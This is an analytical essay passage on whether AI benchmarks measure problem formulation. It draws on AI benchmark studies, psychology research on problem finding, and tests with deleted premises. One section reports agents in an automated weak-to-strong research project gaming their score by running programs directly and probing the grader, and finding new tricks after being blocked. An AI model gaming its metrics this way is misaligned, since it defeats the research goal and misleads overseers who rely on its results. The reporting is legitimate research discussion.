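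More ambitious benchmarks give an AI system more freedom to decide what to look for. In *EurekaBench* (2026), the system has to find an understandable mechanism behind observations that challenged experts' understanding of a scientific problem. It can run experiments, and nobody has fully solved the problems. But specialists with doctorates helped to select the problems, discussed what insights each could yield, and refined the task descriptions and every marking criterion over several rounds.

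*Apodex Discovery* (2026) shows how the need for a score affects which problems are included. A problem had to be important and also offer a credible path from the system's actions to an outcome that people could inspect and verify. The answer could be unknown, but it had to be objectively recognisable once found, which is close to McCarthy's definition of a well-defined problem. A vague but important problem therefore had to be given a success criterion before any AI system received it.

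Some systems even invent their own main problems. Chen and colleagues describe training methods in which one copy of a model sets problems at the edge of what another copy can solve, and both improve. These methods work very well where a program can check the answers. But the problem-setter learns to produce whatever its reward favours, and such systems tend to end up producing a narrow range of problems. If the reward favours problems of the right difficulty, a high reward shows that the problem-setter is good at judging difficulty, but not that its problems are worth solving.

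A system can also revise part of the definition of success. Chen and colleagues report a case in which an automated system ran the later stages of a language model's training over several weeks, choosing the data and training methods itself. Partway through, it detected that its own development score kept reaching new highs while the external results didn't improve, and it began to treat a high development score as a warning sign. The system did question a measure, and it could do so because people had supplied another one, the external results, which it still tried to improve.

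### Changing the words but not the problem

A well-posed item also fixes the wording of its question, and wording affects scores. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (October 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues asked more than twenty models the same benchmark questions in several wordings. For example, "What is the capital of France?" became "Which city is France's capital?" A language model wrote the new versions, and other models removed any that changed the meaning. People who checked 1,072 pairs agreed with this screening in about 97% to 98% of cases.

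A question's "accessibility" is the probability that a model answers it correctly across equivalent wordings, estimated from the share of tested wordings that the model gets right. A model's "accessibility profile" shows how these shares vary across a benchmark's questions. Suppose one model always answers half the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly, while another has a 50% chance on each wording of every question. Both average 50%, but their results differ when a user tries two wordings of a question. If the user needs only one success, the first model succeeds 50% of the time and the second 75%. If both wordings must succeed, the figures are 50% and 25%.

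Such differences are common. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the typical model answered 55% of the questions correctly in some wordings but not in others. The figure was 37% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and between 20% and 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and a tool-use benchmark. Chance explains only part of this. When Qwen-3 8B answered the same TruthfulQA wording twice, only one answer was right 6.6% of the time. With two different wordings, this rose to 17.2%. Many of the models are small or fairly old, so the figures may be lower for the strongest current ones.

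Faghih and colleagues call each wording a "formulation", but they don't measure problem formulation in the sense used here, because the evaluators wrote the new versions and the models only answered them. The screening also removed the kind of change that a good formulator might make. For example, the judges would have rejected rewriting "Which customers will leave?" as "Which customers would an offer persuade to stay?" because it changes the question.

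The study shows that giving every model the same wording doesn't treat them equally, since that wording may suit some better than others. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant variance. Averaging over wordings would reduce it, but the test still wouldn't require any formulation, because every version supplies the same question.

### A research project with its score attached

In an April 2026 project, Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The project shows how much research an AI system can do inside a supplied formulation. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this problem resembles the one people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

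The main experiment used pairs of chatbot replies, and the models had to predict which reply people preferred. The weak model labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model learned from these labels. Suppose the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 80% after training on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

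The two human researchers got their 23% by tuning four published methods and taking the best result. Nine agents reached 97% in five days, using about $18,000 of computing. Under the accuracies assumed above, these results would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods rather than only tune existing ones. But the agents chose for themselves what to try next and changed course when results were poor, which is much of Pólya's kind of formulation.

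The problem and the scoring rule still came from people, and Wen and colleagues point out that most current alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, can't be scored by outcome in this way. They also started each of the nine agents on a different, loosely described research direction. Nine agents run without assigned directions progressed more slowly and ended with a worse result, because they soon converged on a few approaches. So a small amount of human formulation, even a vague suggestion of where to look, improved the outcome.

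The researchers, however, suggest that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, a varied set of attempts may do just as well. That is plausible when a computer can score every attempt and keep the best, but less so when nobody has decided what the best result would look like.

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods also worked on mathematics and coding data. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They then tried one of the stronger methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they hadn't drawn good enough predictions from the larger model, so the failure may be due more to that attempt than to the method.

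The agents also found ways to raise the score without answering the research question. In the coding version, the strong model had to learn from the weak model's labels to recognise correct programs. Some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed both models. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct answer. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

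Running the programs gave correct labels and counted as a success by the supplied score, but it didn't show how a weak model could supervise a strong one. The researchers could reject the result because they knew why they had posed the problem. They concluded that the main difficulty in this kind of research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measures of success, which is part of problem formulation.

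### Items that ask for a formulation

The three-premise argument applies only to items that supply the formulation. Suppose an item contains the manager's complaint about falling sales, the shop's database, and an instruction to write the task a data scientist should work on. Different systems would write different tasks, so their skill at formulation could affect their scores. Kalaitzidis likewise argues that valid benchmarks for open-ended abilities are possible if their designers start from what the ability requires.

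Such an item has no answer key, so a judge would have to decide whether a task about stock shortages is better than one about departing customers. The judge might reward confident writing instead of a good choice of problem. A tester could also have someone carry out the proposed work and then judge the result. Another option is a shadow evaluation, in which an AI system pursues a research question alongside people.

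An item can also supply some parts of the formulation and leave others to the system. If the manager has already decided to study departing customers and asks only how to tell that a customer has left, the answers could show skill at defining success, but not whether the system would have chosen to study departing customers.

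## Whether formulating problems is a different skill from solving them

One objection to items that ask for a formulation is that they would be unnecessary if good solvers were reliably good formulators, because a high solving score would then be enough to identify a good formulator. On this view, solving benchmarks only need to predict formulation skill, even though they don't measure it. Universities similarly choose students by their school exam results.

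How well solving scores predict formulation skill depends on the correlation between the two, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one skill that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. With a correlation of 0.7, for example, solving scores account for 49% of the variation in formulation.

A correlation between solving and formulating also reflects only relative standing, not the level of skill. The best solver could also be the best formulator and still produce an adequate formulation for only one vague problem in five.

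### When the prediction fails

Suppose the skills of solving and formulating problems each follow a bell curve among applicants for a research job, and the two correlate at 0.7. If the employer interviews only the best 10% of solvers, the correlation among the interviewees drops to about 0.37, and solving scores account for only 14% of the variation in their formulation skill. The interviewees are all good solvers, so the small remaining differences in solving are a poor guide to how well they formulate problems. The same applies to people choosing an AI system for difficult research, because they choose among the few strongest models.

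Selecting people by overall success can even make the correlation between the two skills negative. If being good at either skill is enough to get hired, weak solvers are hired only when they formulate problems well, so the weaker solvers on staff may tend to be the better formulators.

Predicting formulation skill from solving skill can also fail after training that targets only one of the two. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, but if someone exercises only their arms for a year, an estimate of their leg strength based on their arm strength will be too high. AI developers have a reason to train models this way, since a program can easily mark answers to well-posed problems. If the training improves solving but not formulation, a rule based on older models will overestimate how well newer ones formulate problems.

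Tests of formulation are therefore still needed despite the objection, because someone has to measure formulation to find the correlation, and measure it again whenever training changes.

### Thirty-one art students and a still life

The best-known study of problem finding took place at a Chicago art school in the 1960s. The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 students, one at a time, an hour to draw a still life. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, each student chose from the same 27 objects (including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism), arranged the chosen ones on an empty table, and drew them.

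About half the students quickly picked their objects and sketched an outline, then spent the rest of the hour finishing it. The others handled more of the objects, rearranged them, changed materials, erased their work, and started again. Some explored for as long as 50 minutes and had to rush the drawing. The researchers counted this exploration as problem finding, because nobody had told the students what their picture should be about.

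Art critics rated the explorers' drawings as more original and more aesthetically appealing. In *Encontrar problemas y creatividad*, a Spanish translation of a chapter from their 1976 book *The Creative Vision*, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi (1984) report that the more original artists considered many objects, even if they used only a few, and experimented with different tools and arrangements. These artists also put off deciding what the picture would be and remained unsure whether it was finished.

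The correlations are less consistent than this description suggests. *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding* (Abdulla, 2016) lists four correlations between problem finding and creativity from the study: 0.13, 0.25, 0.48 and 0.54. These are rough estimates because the study had so few students. The 95% confidence interval for the largest runs from 0.23 to 0.75, and the intervals for the two smallest include zero. In 1976 Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method and reported a negative relationship between formulating problems and solving them. Abdulla lists four correlations from their study, ranging from −0.45 to 0.65.

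Five years after graduation, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi traced 27 of the students and checked for gallery shows, sales and other signs of a career in art. According to Sawyer, who was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student, those who had explored more at art school were far more successful. Eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art altogether. This is a striking result for a one-hour drawing task, but an art career also depends on money, contacts and persistence, and a student who keeps rearranging objects for 50 minutes may just care more about art.

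The study supports the idea that formulation affects success in open-ended work. The explorers had less time to draw and still got better ratings, so extra time on execution can't explain their advantage. But the study is weaker evidence that formulation is a separate skill. To show that, the researchers would also have had to ask the students to draw a picture someone else had planned, and see whether the same students did best.

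Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi thought formulating problems was a separate skill from solving them, and called it "a faculty of a different order". Csikszentmihalyi (2014), in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, reprinted a reply to Herbert Simon titled "Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One". Simon's view that ill-structured problems need no new kind of process could be right even if the skills are separate. Sprinters and marathon runners both run, for example, but being good at one kind of race doesn't make someone good at the other.

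### An average over forty studies

*Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants in total. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32), which means that problem finding accounts for about 5% of the variation in creativity.

The individual results also vary far more than chance would explain. In Abdulla's dissertation, which reports the same analysis in more detail, the 196 correlations run from −0.50 to 0.99, and about 99% of the variation between them reflects real differences between studies. The 0.99 correlation comes from a sample of 2,636 people and is higher than the correlation between people's scores when they take most psychological tests twice. Without it, the average falls slightly, to 0.196. One check also suggested publication bias, though other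 differences between small and large studies can produce the same result.

The figure most relevant to the objection from correlation is the average for studies that measured creativity through problem solving, which was 0.204, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.37. However, Abdulla included only solving tasks that require divergent thinking, which means producing many varied ideas instead of finding one correct answer. The average therefore omits the tasks most like benchmark items.

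Random error in tests lowers the correlation between them, so formulating and solving problems could be one skill even if scores on the two correlate weakly. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If both tests had a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.204 would rise to 0.29. To raise it to 1, the reliabilities would have to be about 0.2, which would make the scores mostly noise. Random error alone is therefore unlikely to explain such a low average correlation.

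Tests can also make two skills look more closely related than they are. In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?* (2021), Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues gave 90 sixth graders three tests. In one, the students listed uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush. In another, they listed things an abstract figure might represent. In the problem-finding test, they listed problems, such as ones they might have with their friends.

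Scores on the problem-finding test correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 with scores on the uses test, but at only 0.14 to 0.31 with scores on the figure test. The figure test was less reliable, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. The problem-finding and uses tests both start from a verbal prompt, so a child who is quick with words can do well on both. The children also never had to choose which of their problems was worth solving. A high correlation between tests like these might therefore be weak evidence about problem formulation in the sense used here.

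### Posing and solving problems in mathematics

School mathematics allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask students both to write problems and to solve them. Edward Silver and Jinfa Cai did this with more than 500 middle school students in their 1996 paper, *An Investigation of U.S. and Chinese Students' Mathematical Problem Posing*. For the writing part, students had to pose three questions about a driving situation. Given a story about friends sharing the driving on a trip, for instance, a student might ask who drove furthest, or how much longer the trip would have to be for everyone to drive equally far.

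Later researchers describe Silver and Cai's finding as a high correlation, with better solvers posing more mathematical problems. In a smaller study from 1986, Ellerton asked eight high-ability and eight low-ability children to write a problem that their friends would find difficult, and the more able children wrote more complex problems. That comparison probably exaggerates the relationship, because it leaves out children of average ability.

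Other results are weaker. Abdulla lists five correlations, ranging from 0.13 to 0.80, from a 2013 study of problem posing and solving among Chinese primary school children. Silver and Mamona found no obvious link between posing and solving among middle school mathematics teachers. Selection might explain the difference, since mathematics teachers are all fairly good at school mathematics, just as the interviewees had all done well on the solving test.

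Solving ability plausibly helps with these tasks, because to write a difficult but solvable problem, a student has to foresee roughly how the solution will go. But the researcher has already chosen the situation and decided that the question should be mathematical. A student can pose three excellent questions about a car journey without having to make a choice like the shop manager's between customers, prices and stock. Silver and Cai's study is therefore good evidence that solving ability correlates with one part of framing, but it doesn't test whether good solvers also choose worthwhile questions.

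### Solving as a requirement for formulating

It could also be that good formulators are nearly always good solvers, but many good solvers formulate badly. The psychologist Patricia Arlin proposed something like this in the 1970s. She showed 60 people a collection of objects and asked them to raise questions about it. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi report that each person raised between 2 and 31 questions, with average quality ranging from 1.4 to 4.7 on a six-point scale.

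Arlin argued that people good at finding problems should also have reached what Jean Piaget called formal operations, the stage at which someone can reason systematically about abstract possibilities. She expected many people at that stage to still be poor at finding problems. However, when Cropper, Meck and Ash repeated the study in 1977, they found no relationship between formal operations and skill at finding problems.

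If Arlin's pattern held for AI systems, problem-solving benchmarks could rule out the weakest formulators but couldn't identify the best. A model that solved nearly every task might formulate problems well or badly, and people are most likely to give vague problems to such models.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

AI models seem to provide better evidence for the objection. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, uses these correlations to combine many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. If a model's coding score predicts its mathematics score, it might seem reasonable to expect such scores to predict its skill at formulating problems too.

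Epoch AI offers two explanations for the correlations between models' scores in different subjects. AI companies may improve their models in each subject separately, perhaps by buying training data for each, and make sure every new model is better at most of them. In that case, formulation would improve only if companies worked on it too. Alternatively, models may have a general ability, comparable to IQ in people, that raises all the scores. Formulation might then improve as well, but only as far as it depends on that ability.

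The correlations can't show which of these is true of formulation, because formulation isn't one of the things being correlated. A general factor calculated from a set of benchmarks summarises what they have in common. If nearly all of them supply a clear task and a checkable answer, the factor could be general skill at tasks of that kind. Adding another hundred such benchmarks would make the factor more precise but wouldn't show whether it extends to formulation.

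There is some evidence that models' abilities extend beyond what they have practised. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But these tasks have clear goals, and Epoch AI says it is unclear how far the improvement extends to work that is harder to verify. In another Epoch AI test, models play a long strategy board game repeatedly. They play reasonably well from the start but have shown little sign of improving with practice, so at least one ability, learning from practice, has lagged behind the general improvement.

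Scores can also rise together simply because newer models are better at most things. The following invented scores show how misleading this can be:

| Year | Model | Solving | Formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | C | 50 | 35 |
| 2 | D | 55 | 30 |
| 3 | E | 80 | 55 |
| 3 | F | 85 | 50 |

Across all six models, the correlation between solving and formulating scores is 0.97. Yet in every year the better solver is the worse formulator, so a buyer in year 3 who wanted the better formulator would pick the wrong model by relying on solving scores. Anthropic's figures on its own models are similarly ambiguous. Its newer models became better both at speeding up code and at suggesting the next step in a research project, but both skills would have improved over time whether or not one depends on the other.

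### What would settle the question for models

A fair comparison would use models of similar age and cost, and at least two tests of each skill in different formats. Suppose the two formulation tests correlate at 0.8, and so do the two solving tests. If the formulation tests correlate with the solving tests at only 0.4, the skills are at least partly separate, because unreliable tests can't explain the low figure. If that correlation is also 0.8, the tests give no reason to distinguish the skills. A correlation between one test of each kind, such as CruxBench's correlation with general capability, can't show whether the tests share a skill or just a format.

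A training experiment would be more convincing because it deliberately changes one skill. Researchers could train one copy of a model on well-posed problems, train a second on formulating vague ones, and leave a third as it is. The skills would be separate if each kind of training improved the skill it targeted and left the other roughly unchanged. If training on either skill improved both, by about as much as their earlier relationship predicted, that would be strong evidence for a single skill.

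The second copy is also a check on the formulation test. If even direct training on formulation didn't raise its score, the test might be too crude to detect improvement, and the first copy's flat score would mean little. Conversely, if a judge rewards polished writing, training on well-posed problems might raise the formulation score merely by making the model's explanations clearer.

The result could easily fall in between, with training on solving producing, say, half the predicted improvement in formulation. Solving scores would then still give a rough ranking of models, but they would overstate how much the newest ones had improved at formulation.

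Formulation may also be several skills. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi doubted that anyone could build a general test of problem finding, because it seems to depend on deep knowledge of a particular field. Framing a question may be a different skill from choosing one worth asking, and the mathematics studies tested only framing. If framing is closely related to solving ability and choosing isn't, a single correlation between formulating and solving would hide that difference.

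## Dividing problem formulation into skills that can be tested separately

If framing a question and choosing one worth asking are different skills, a single score for formulation combines them. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of what language models can do, has one entry for "problem framing and goal specification", under planning and decision-making. A developer whose model did badly on that entry wouldn't know whether the model had misunderstood the situation, failed to ask for a vital fact, or set the wrong goal.

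The table below divides problem formulation into eight parts, based on what a tester could give a system and what the system should return. The division is meant to be practical and is not a theory of how minds or models work.

| Skill | Input | Expected output | Possible ground truth | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something needs explaining | Raw records, with no hint of trouble | The observation that doesn't fit, or "nothing unusual" | An oddity that the tester planted | Spotting extreme values |
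| Detecting a defective question | A question that may rest on a false or contradictory premise | The defect, or confirmation that the question is sound | A defect that the tester inserted | Knowing the relevant facts |
| Obtaining missing information | An incomplete request and someone to ask | A question that gets the missing fact | The fact that the tester removed | Asking questions out of habit |
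| Framing and reframing | A vague situation, or a question that has got someone stuck | A question that opens a better route | Whether the same solver does better with the new question | Paraphrasing |
| Breaking a question into informative parts | One main question | Smaller questions whose answers narrow down the main one | How far those answers narrow it down, when the tester knows the main answer | Writing a list of steps |
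| Choosing among questions | Several questions and a limited budget | A choice or a ranking | Results from people who pursued the questions | Predicting what will be popular |
| Defining success | A chosen question | A measure, and the level that counts as success | Cases that people already agree are successes or failures | Naming the usual metric |
| Recognising when to reformulate or stop | A project under way, with its results so far | Continue, change the question, or stop | Past projects with known outcomes | Giving up when work gets hard |

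A test can easily measure the skill in the last column by accident. A system that answers every request with three questions will often ask for the missing fact by chance. The tester should include some complete requests and penalise needless questions. Tests of noticing, defective questions and stopping also need cases where nothing is wrong.

Ground truth is also much better for some skills than for others. A tester who deletes the delivery date from an order knows exactly what is missing. But a laboratory that pursues one of five research questions usually doesn't learn what the other four would have yielded.

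### A test of reframing alone

*Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested one kind of reframing separately. A language model rewrote problems from eight mathematics, logic and coding benchmarks by splitting them into subgoals, recasting them as a different type of task, or removing the story to expose the underlying structure. Eight models then tried to solve the original and rewritten versions, given the same instructions for both. The correct answer stayed the same, so the researchers could measure a rewrite by how often it led to that answer.

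Picking the best version of each problem after seeing the results raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 percentage points. That figure exaggerates what a solver could achieve in practice, because it counts a success if any of several versions worked. However, extra attempts at the original wording raised accuracy much less.

Choosing a rewrite in advance was harder. On new problems, GPT-4o's unaided choices lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, but a simple rule learned from the earlier results raised accuracy by 11 points on the problems it selected for rewriting. Producing a new frame and knowing when to use it may therefore be separate skills too.

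These rewrites change more than the wording, but the rules required each one to keep the original goal and the same set of correct answers. That excludes reframings like the one in a story by Getzels, which Reiter-Palmon, Mumford and colleagues (1997) quote in *Problem Construction and Creativity*. A car gets a flat tyre on a deserted road and has no jack. Its occupants ask, "Where can we get a jack?" and walk several miles back to a service station. The occupants of another car in the same situation ask, "How can we raise the automobile?" They notice a barn with a pulley for lifting hay, and use that.

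Under the rules of Zhang and colleagues, nobody could rewrite the first question as the second, because the pulley answers only one of them.

### Two divisions from psychology

Michael Mumford and his colleagues proposed in 1994 that people build new problems out of old ones. According to Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, the model assumes that people remember a past problem as a bundle of goals, key information, procedures and constraints. Details of a new situation bring some of these bundles to mind, and people usually apply the one they recall most strongly, which is quick. If none fits well, they may select several, take the relevant elements from each, and combine them into a new problem. The shop manager, for example, might draw on memories of a price war and a warehouse strike to decide what to find out about her falling sales.

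To test this model, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues asked 195 undergraduates to restate problems in as many ways as they could. Three judges rated the restatements for quality and originality, with moderate agreement (coefficients of 0.66 and 0.64). The students also solved six other problems about school, social life and leadership. Students who were better at restating problems produced better and more original solutions, particularly when the problem contained information that didn't fit together.

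The paper also describes an earlier experiment suggesting that restating a problem can itself improve the solution. Marketing students designed an advertising campaign for a holographic television. Those who had to restate the task first came up with better and more original campaigns than those who started immediately.

Abdulla and Cramond (2019), in *The Creative Problem Finding Hierarchy*, took a different approach. They reviewed 199 works, found at least 13 terms for finding a problem, and proposed five processes, running from the least defined problems to the most defined:

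1. In problem discovery, the problem doesn't exist yet and someone has to invent it.
2. In problem formulation (a narrower use of the term than the one here), the problem doesn't exist yet either, but the available information suggests it.
3. In problem construction, the problem exists but needs a new form.
4. In problem identification, the problem exists but the person still has to find it.
5. In problem definition, the person knows about the problem and has to pin it down.

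Producing ideas matters most at the top of this list, evaluating them matters most at the bottom, and construction needs both equally.

The two accounts divide problem formulation differently. Mumford's model describes steps that a person might go through on a single problem, while the hierarchy describes processes for different starting situations. A test based on Mumford's model could give everyone the same situation and check which goals and constraints they considered, whereas one based on the hierarchy would vary how much of the problem existed at the start. The accounts also differ on where problems come from. Mumford's model starts with cues in a situation and memories of similar ones, but the hierarchy puts discovery, a partly unconscious process with no information about the problem, at the top.

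There is little evidence that the five processes are separate. Abdulla acknowledges that it is hard to observe them, or to tell how much of each is producing ideas and how much is evaluating them. His dissertation also suggests that researchers' findings did not depend on which term they used.

Neither account treats choosing among questions as a separate skill, although both involve evaluation. In the undergraduate study, for instance, the researchers had already chosen the situations. The case for testing whether someone knows when to reformulate is stronger, because Abdulla argues that people find problems throughout problem solving.

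A much older set of tests, described in Frederiksen and Ward's *Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving* (1978), comes closer to the eight-part division. The tests asked about 3,500 applicants to graduate schools in psychology to formulate hypotheses, evaluate proposals, solve methodological problems, and devise ways to measure psychological constructs. The last task resembles defining success. Scores had only low correlations with scores on the GRE, a standard admissions exam. This is some evidence that such skills differ from answering exam questions, but the correlations were lowest for the number of ideas people produced, which is a poor measure of their quality.

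### The parts of a finished formulation

A tester can also divide the finished problem statement into parts. *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) describes a system that reads papers on a topic and looks for unresolved patterns, such as several methods failing under the same condition. It then writes research problems in a standard form.

One of its problems concerns bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. Here a network links the options, and the conditions suddenly change from time to time. In plainer words, the formulation looks like this:

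| Part | What SGHA wrote |
|---|---|
| Variables | The options, the network, the conditions at each time, the times when they change, the algorithm's policy, and its regret (the reward it misses by choosing badly) |
| Assumptions | Keep the network and the sudden changes. Drop the usual assumption that conditions always come from the same distribution. Question whether reliable learning is possible. |
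| Objective | Find the conditions that are necessary and sufficient for reliable learning |
| Constraints | The network restricts the sets of options |
| Success criterion | Establish a precise boundary between cases where the network helps and cases where it makes matters worse |
| Points a person must still define | The network structure, the pattern of changes, the feedback that the algorithm receives, and "boundary" |

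The form makes it easy to see that SGHA has filled in the success criterion without settling what would count as success. The criterion requires a precise boundary, but the last row lists "boundary" as a term that someone still has to define. That admission is useful to a researcher, but a marker who only checked that each part was present would miss the gap.

Gharat and Komiyama had five language models rate 15 of SGHA's problems on a scale up to 10. SGHA averaged 5.99 for overall quality. Another system, AI-Scientist-v2, averaged 4.55 with the same small model as SGHA and 5.84 with the much stronger Claude Opus. SGHA scored much higher than the Opus version for stating what was still ambiguous (7.61 against 3.57), but lower for clarity and technical detail.

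The scoring rules favoured SGHA's form. They limited the ambiguity score to 6 if a proposal had no field for missing definitions, and only SGHA's proposals had one. This limit can't explain the whole lead, since the Opus version averaged well below 6. But the judges also had to treat blank fields as missing, so the comparison partly measures whether a proposal filled in a form. None of the ten criteria covered whether solving the problem would matter to anyone.

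SGHA can also return no problem when the evidence is weak. It produced no final problem from 50 papers on bandits, but two from 100. This is a simple form of abstaining, though the experiment can't show whether the 50 papers contained anything worth pursuing.

### Passing every part with a poor problem

Suppose a laboratory has built a model that identifies tomato diseases from photographs. The model is correct on 95% of the laboratory's test photographs but only 60% of those farmers send in. The laboratory asks an AI system what to study next, and tests that system on each of the eight skills.

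The system notices the gap in accuracy. When the laboratory asks, "Why are farmers such bad photographers?", the system points out that nobody has shown that the photographs are bad. It requests a sample, which shows that farmers photograph whole plants against soil and sky, while the test photographs show single leaves on white paper. It therefore changes the question to whether the background reduces the model's accuracy.

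The system then splits this question into two informative ones: whether accuracy falls when the test leaves are pasted onto pictures of soil, and whether it rises when the farmers' photographs are cropped to a single leaf. When the laboratory offers five possible projects, the system and three experts all rank this one first. The system defines success as 90% accuracy on photographs from farms that were not in the model's training data, and specifies that the idea should be abandoned if changing the background makes no difference.

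A fair marker would pass the system on every part, because these are all sensible answers. But suppose the laboratory looks at what happened after 1,000 of the farmers' photographs and finds that the model made 400 mistakes. In 300 of them, it confused two fungal diseases that farmers treat with the same spray, so the mistake didn't matter. In another 90, the plant was already past saving. Only in the other 10 could the right answer have saved the plant. Of the 600 correct answers, 450 also came too late to save the plant.

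Perfect accuracy would therefore save at most 10 plants. Persuading farmers to photograph their plants earlier might save up to 450, if the model can recognise the diseases at that stage.

The system passed because the tests never required it to ask why anyone wanted an accurate diagnosis. The laboratory had described low accuracy as the problem, and all five projects were ways to raise accuracy. The experts ranked only those five, so their agreement with the system doesn't show that any of the projects was worth doing. A system that suggested studying the delay instead might have lost marks for not choosing from the list.

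### What separate tests gain and lose

Separate tests are still useful for diagnosis. Two systems might each produce a good formulation in only 30% of projects, one because it rarely asks for missing facts and the other because it keeps choosing trivial questions. Their overall scores would be the same, but their developers would need to fix different things.

Separate tests are also quicker to score. If each complete project takes two weeks, a tester may only have time for 20. A success rate of 30% on 20 projects has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre system from a fairly good one. With 1,000 short items that a program can mark, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

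The drawback of testing these skills separately is that each test gives the system something it would otherwise have to produce. A test of choosing between questions, for example, supplies the list of questions. Like a well-posed benchmark, it therefore doesn't measure whether the system could have produced what it was given.

*How Far Are We?* (2026), which compares language models with human experts on problems from a mathematical modelling contest, shows why testers accept this drawback. A language model split each problem into subtasks, and experts revised the subtasks until they covered everything the problem required. Every model received the same subtasks, which kept evaluators from confusing a requirement that a model had overlooked with one it had handled badly. The models still had to state their assumptions and build a mathematical model for each subtask, but their scores don't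 show whether they would have found all the requirements themselves.

Testing one skill at a time also hides how the skills combine. *Process-Based Measures of Creative Problem-Solving Skills* (Costanza, Mumford and colleagues, 1997) notes that earlier psychological studies had each focused on a single process, and reports a study that gave 137 undergraduates a battery of tests to examine the processes together. But even a full set of scores might not show how well someone handles their own earlier mistakes. If a system gets each of the eight parts right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right in only 43% of projects. The figure could be higher if the system catches some errors later, or lower if one bad decision leads to others.

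An end-to-end test should therefore start with the situation and leave the intermediate steps to the system. In the tomato case, the system would get the laboratory's records, including when each photograph arrived and what happened to the plant, without being told that accuracy was the problem. It would list questions, choose one, and work with the consequences, and it could go back and change the question. Some test cases should contain nothing worth studying, so that a system can't succeed by always proposing a project. The marker would compare the final formulation with the purpose of the work, in this case saving plants.

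A tester can partly diagnose where a system fails by repeating the test with an expert's answer supplied at one stage. Suppose a system produces a good formulation in 20% of cases on its own, in 50% when an expert chooses the question, and in 25% when an expert defines success. This suggests that choosing the question is its main weakness. But the 25% may be low only because a good definition of success helps little when the question is badly chosen, so the tester should also try supplying both.

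## Tests with missing information, false premises or unstated goals

Researchers can test a single part of problem formulation by deleting a fact from a well-posed problem, adding a false one or withholding the goal, and seeing how the system responds. It might point out the defect, ask for what is missing, state an assumption and continue, or answer as if nothing were wrong.

This design keeps the ground truth because the tester still has the original problem. The tester only has to judge whether the system found the defect, not whether its formulation is good. The detection rate is the share of damaged problems that the system questions, and the false-alarm rate is the share of undamaged problems that it questions.

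### Deleting a premise or a goal

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied this design to mathematics in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*. One of their original problems gives a bicycle's speed as 20 feet per minute and asks for the speed in inches per second, which is 4. One damaged version leaves out the speed, and another leaves out the question.

To make the incomplete problems, the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek R1, split each original problem into its goal, premises and background. They removed the goal or one premise, and the model rewrote the rest as ordinary text. To check that something really was missing, the model also had to give at least two interpretations of each incomplete problem, and people reviewed a sample. The final test has 1,311 incomplete problems drawn from MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and the easier part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

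Five reasoning models took the test twice, first with only the problem and then with an added instruction to ask a question if they needed information. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the five.

| Source and prompt | Asked when a premise was missing | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked about a sound problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500, problem only | 21–34% | 4–35% | 0–0.4% |
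| MATH 500, with instruction | 49–56% | 35–58% | 0–2.5% |
| Omni-MATH, problem only | 19–32% | 3–21% | 2–4% |
| Omni-MATH, with instruction | 44–53% | 40–58% | 4–8% |

The models rarely asked needless questions, but even with the instruction they missed about half of the defects. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

One added sentence roughly doubled the detection rate, so part of the problem was that the models could have asked but didn't. The reasoning returned by two of the models supports this. When a premise was missing and these models didn't ask, they had recognised the need for clarification in their reasoning in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. In one case, the model reasoned that it might give a wrong answer if it didn't ask, then answered anyway. When the goal was missing, the models that didn't ask nearly always made one up. The final answer alone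 doesn't show a developer whether a model overlooked a gap or noticed it and carried on.

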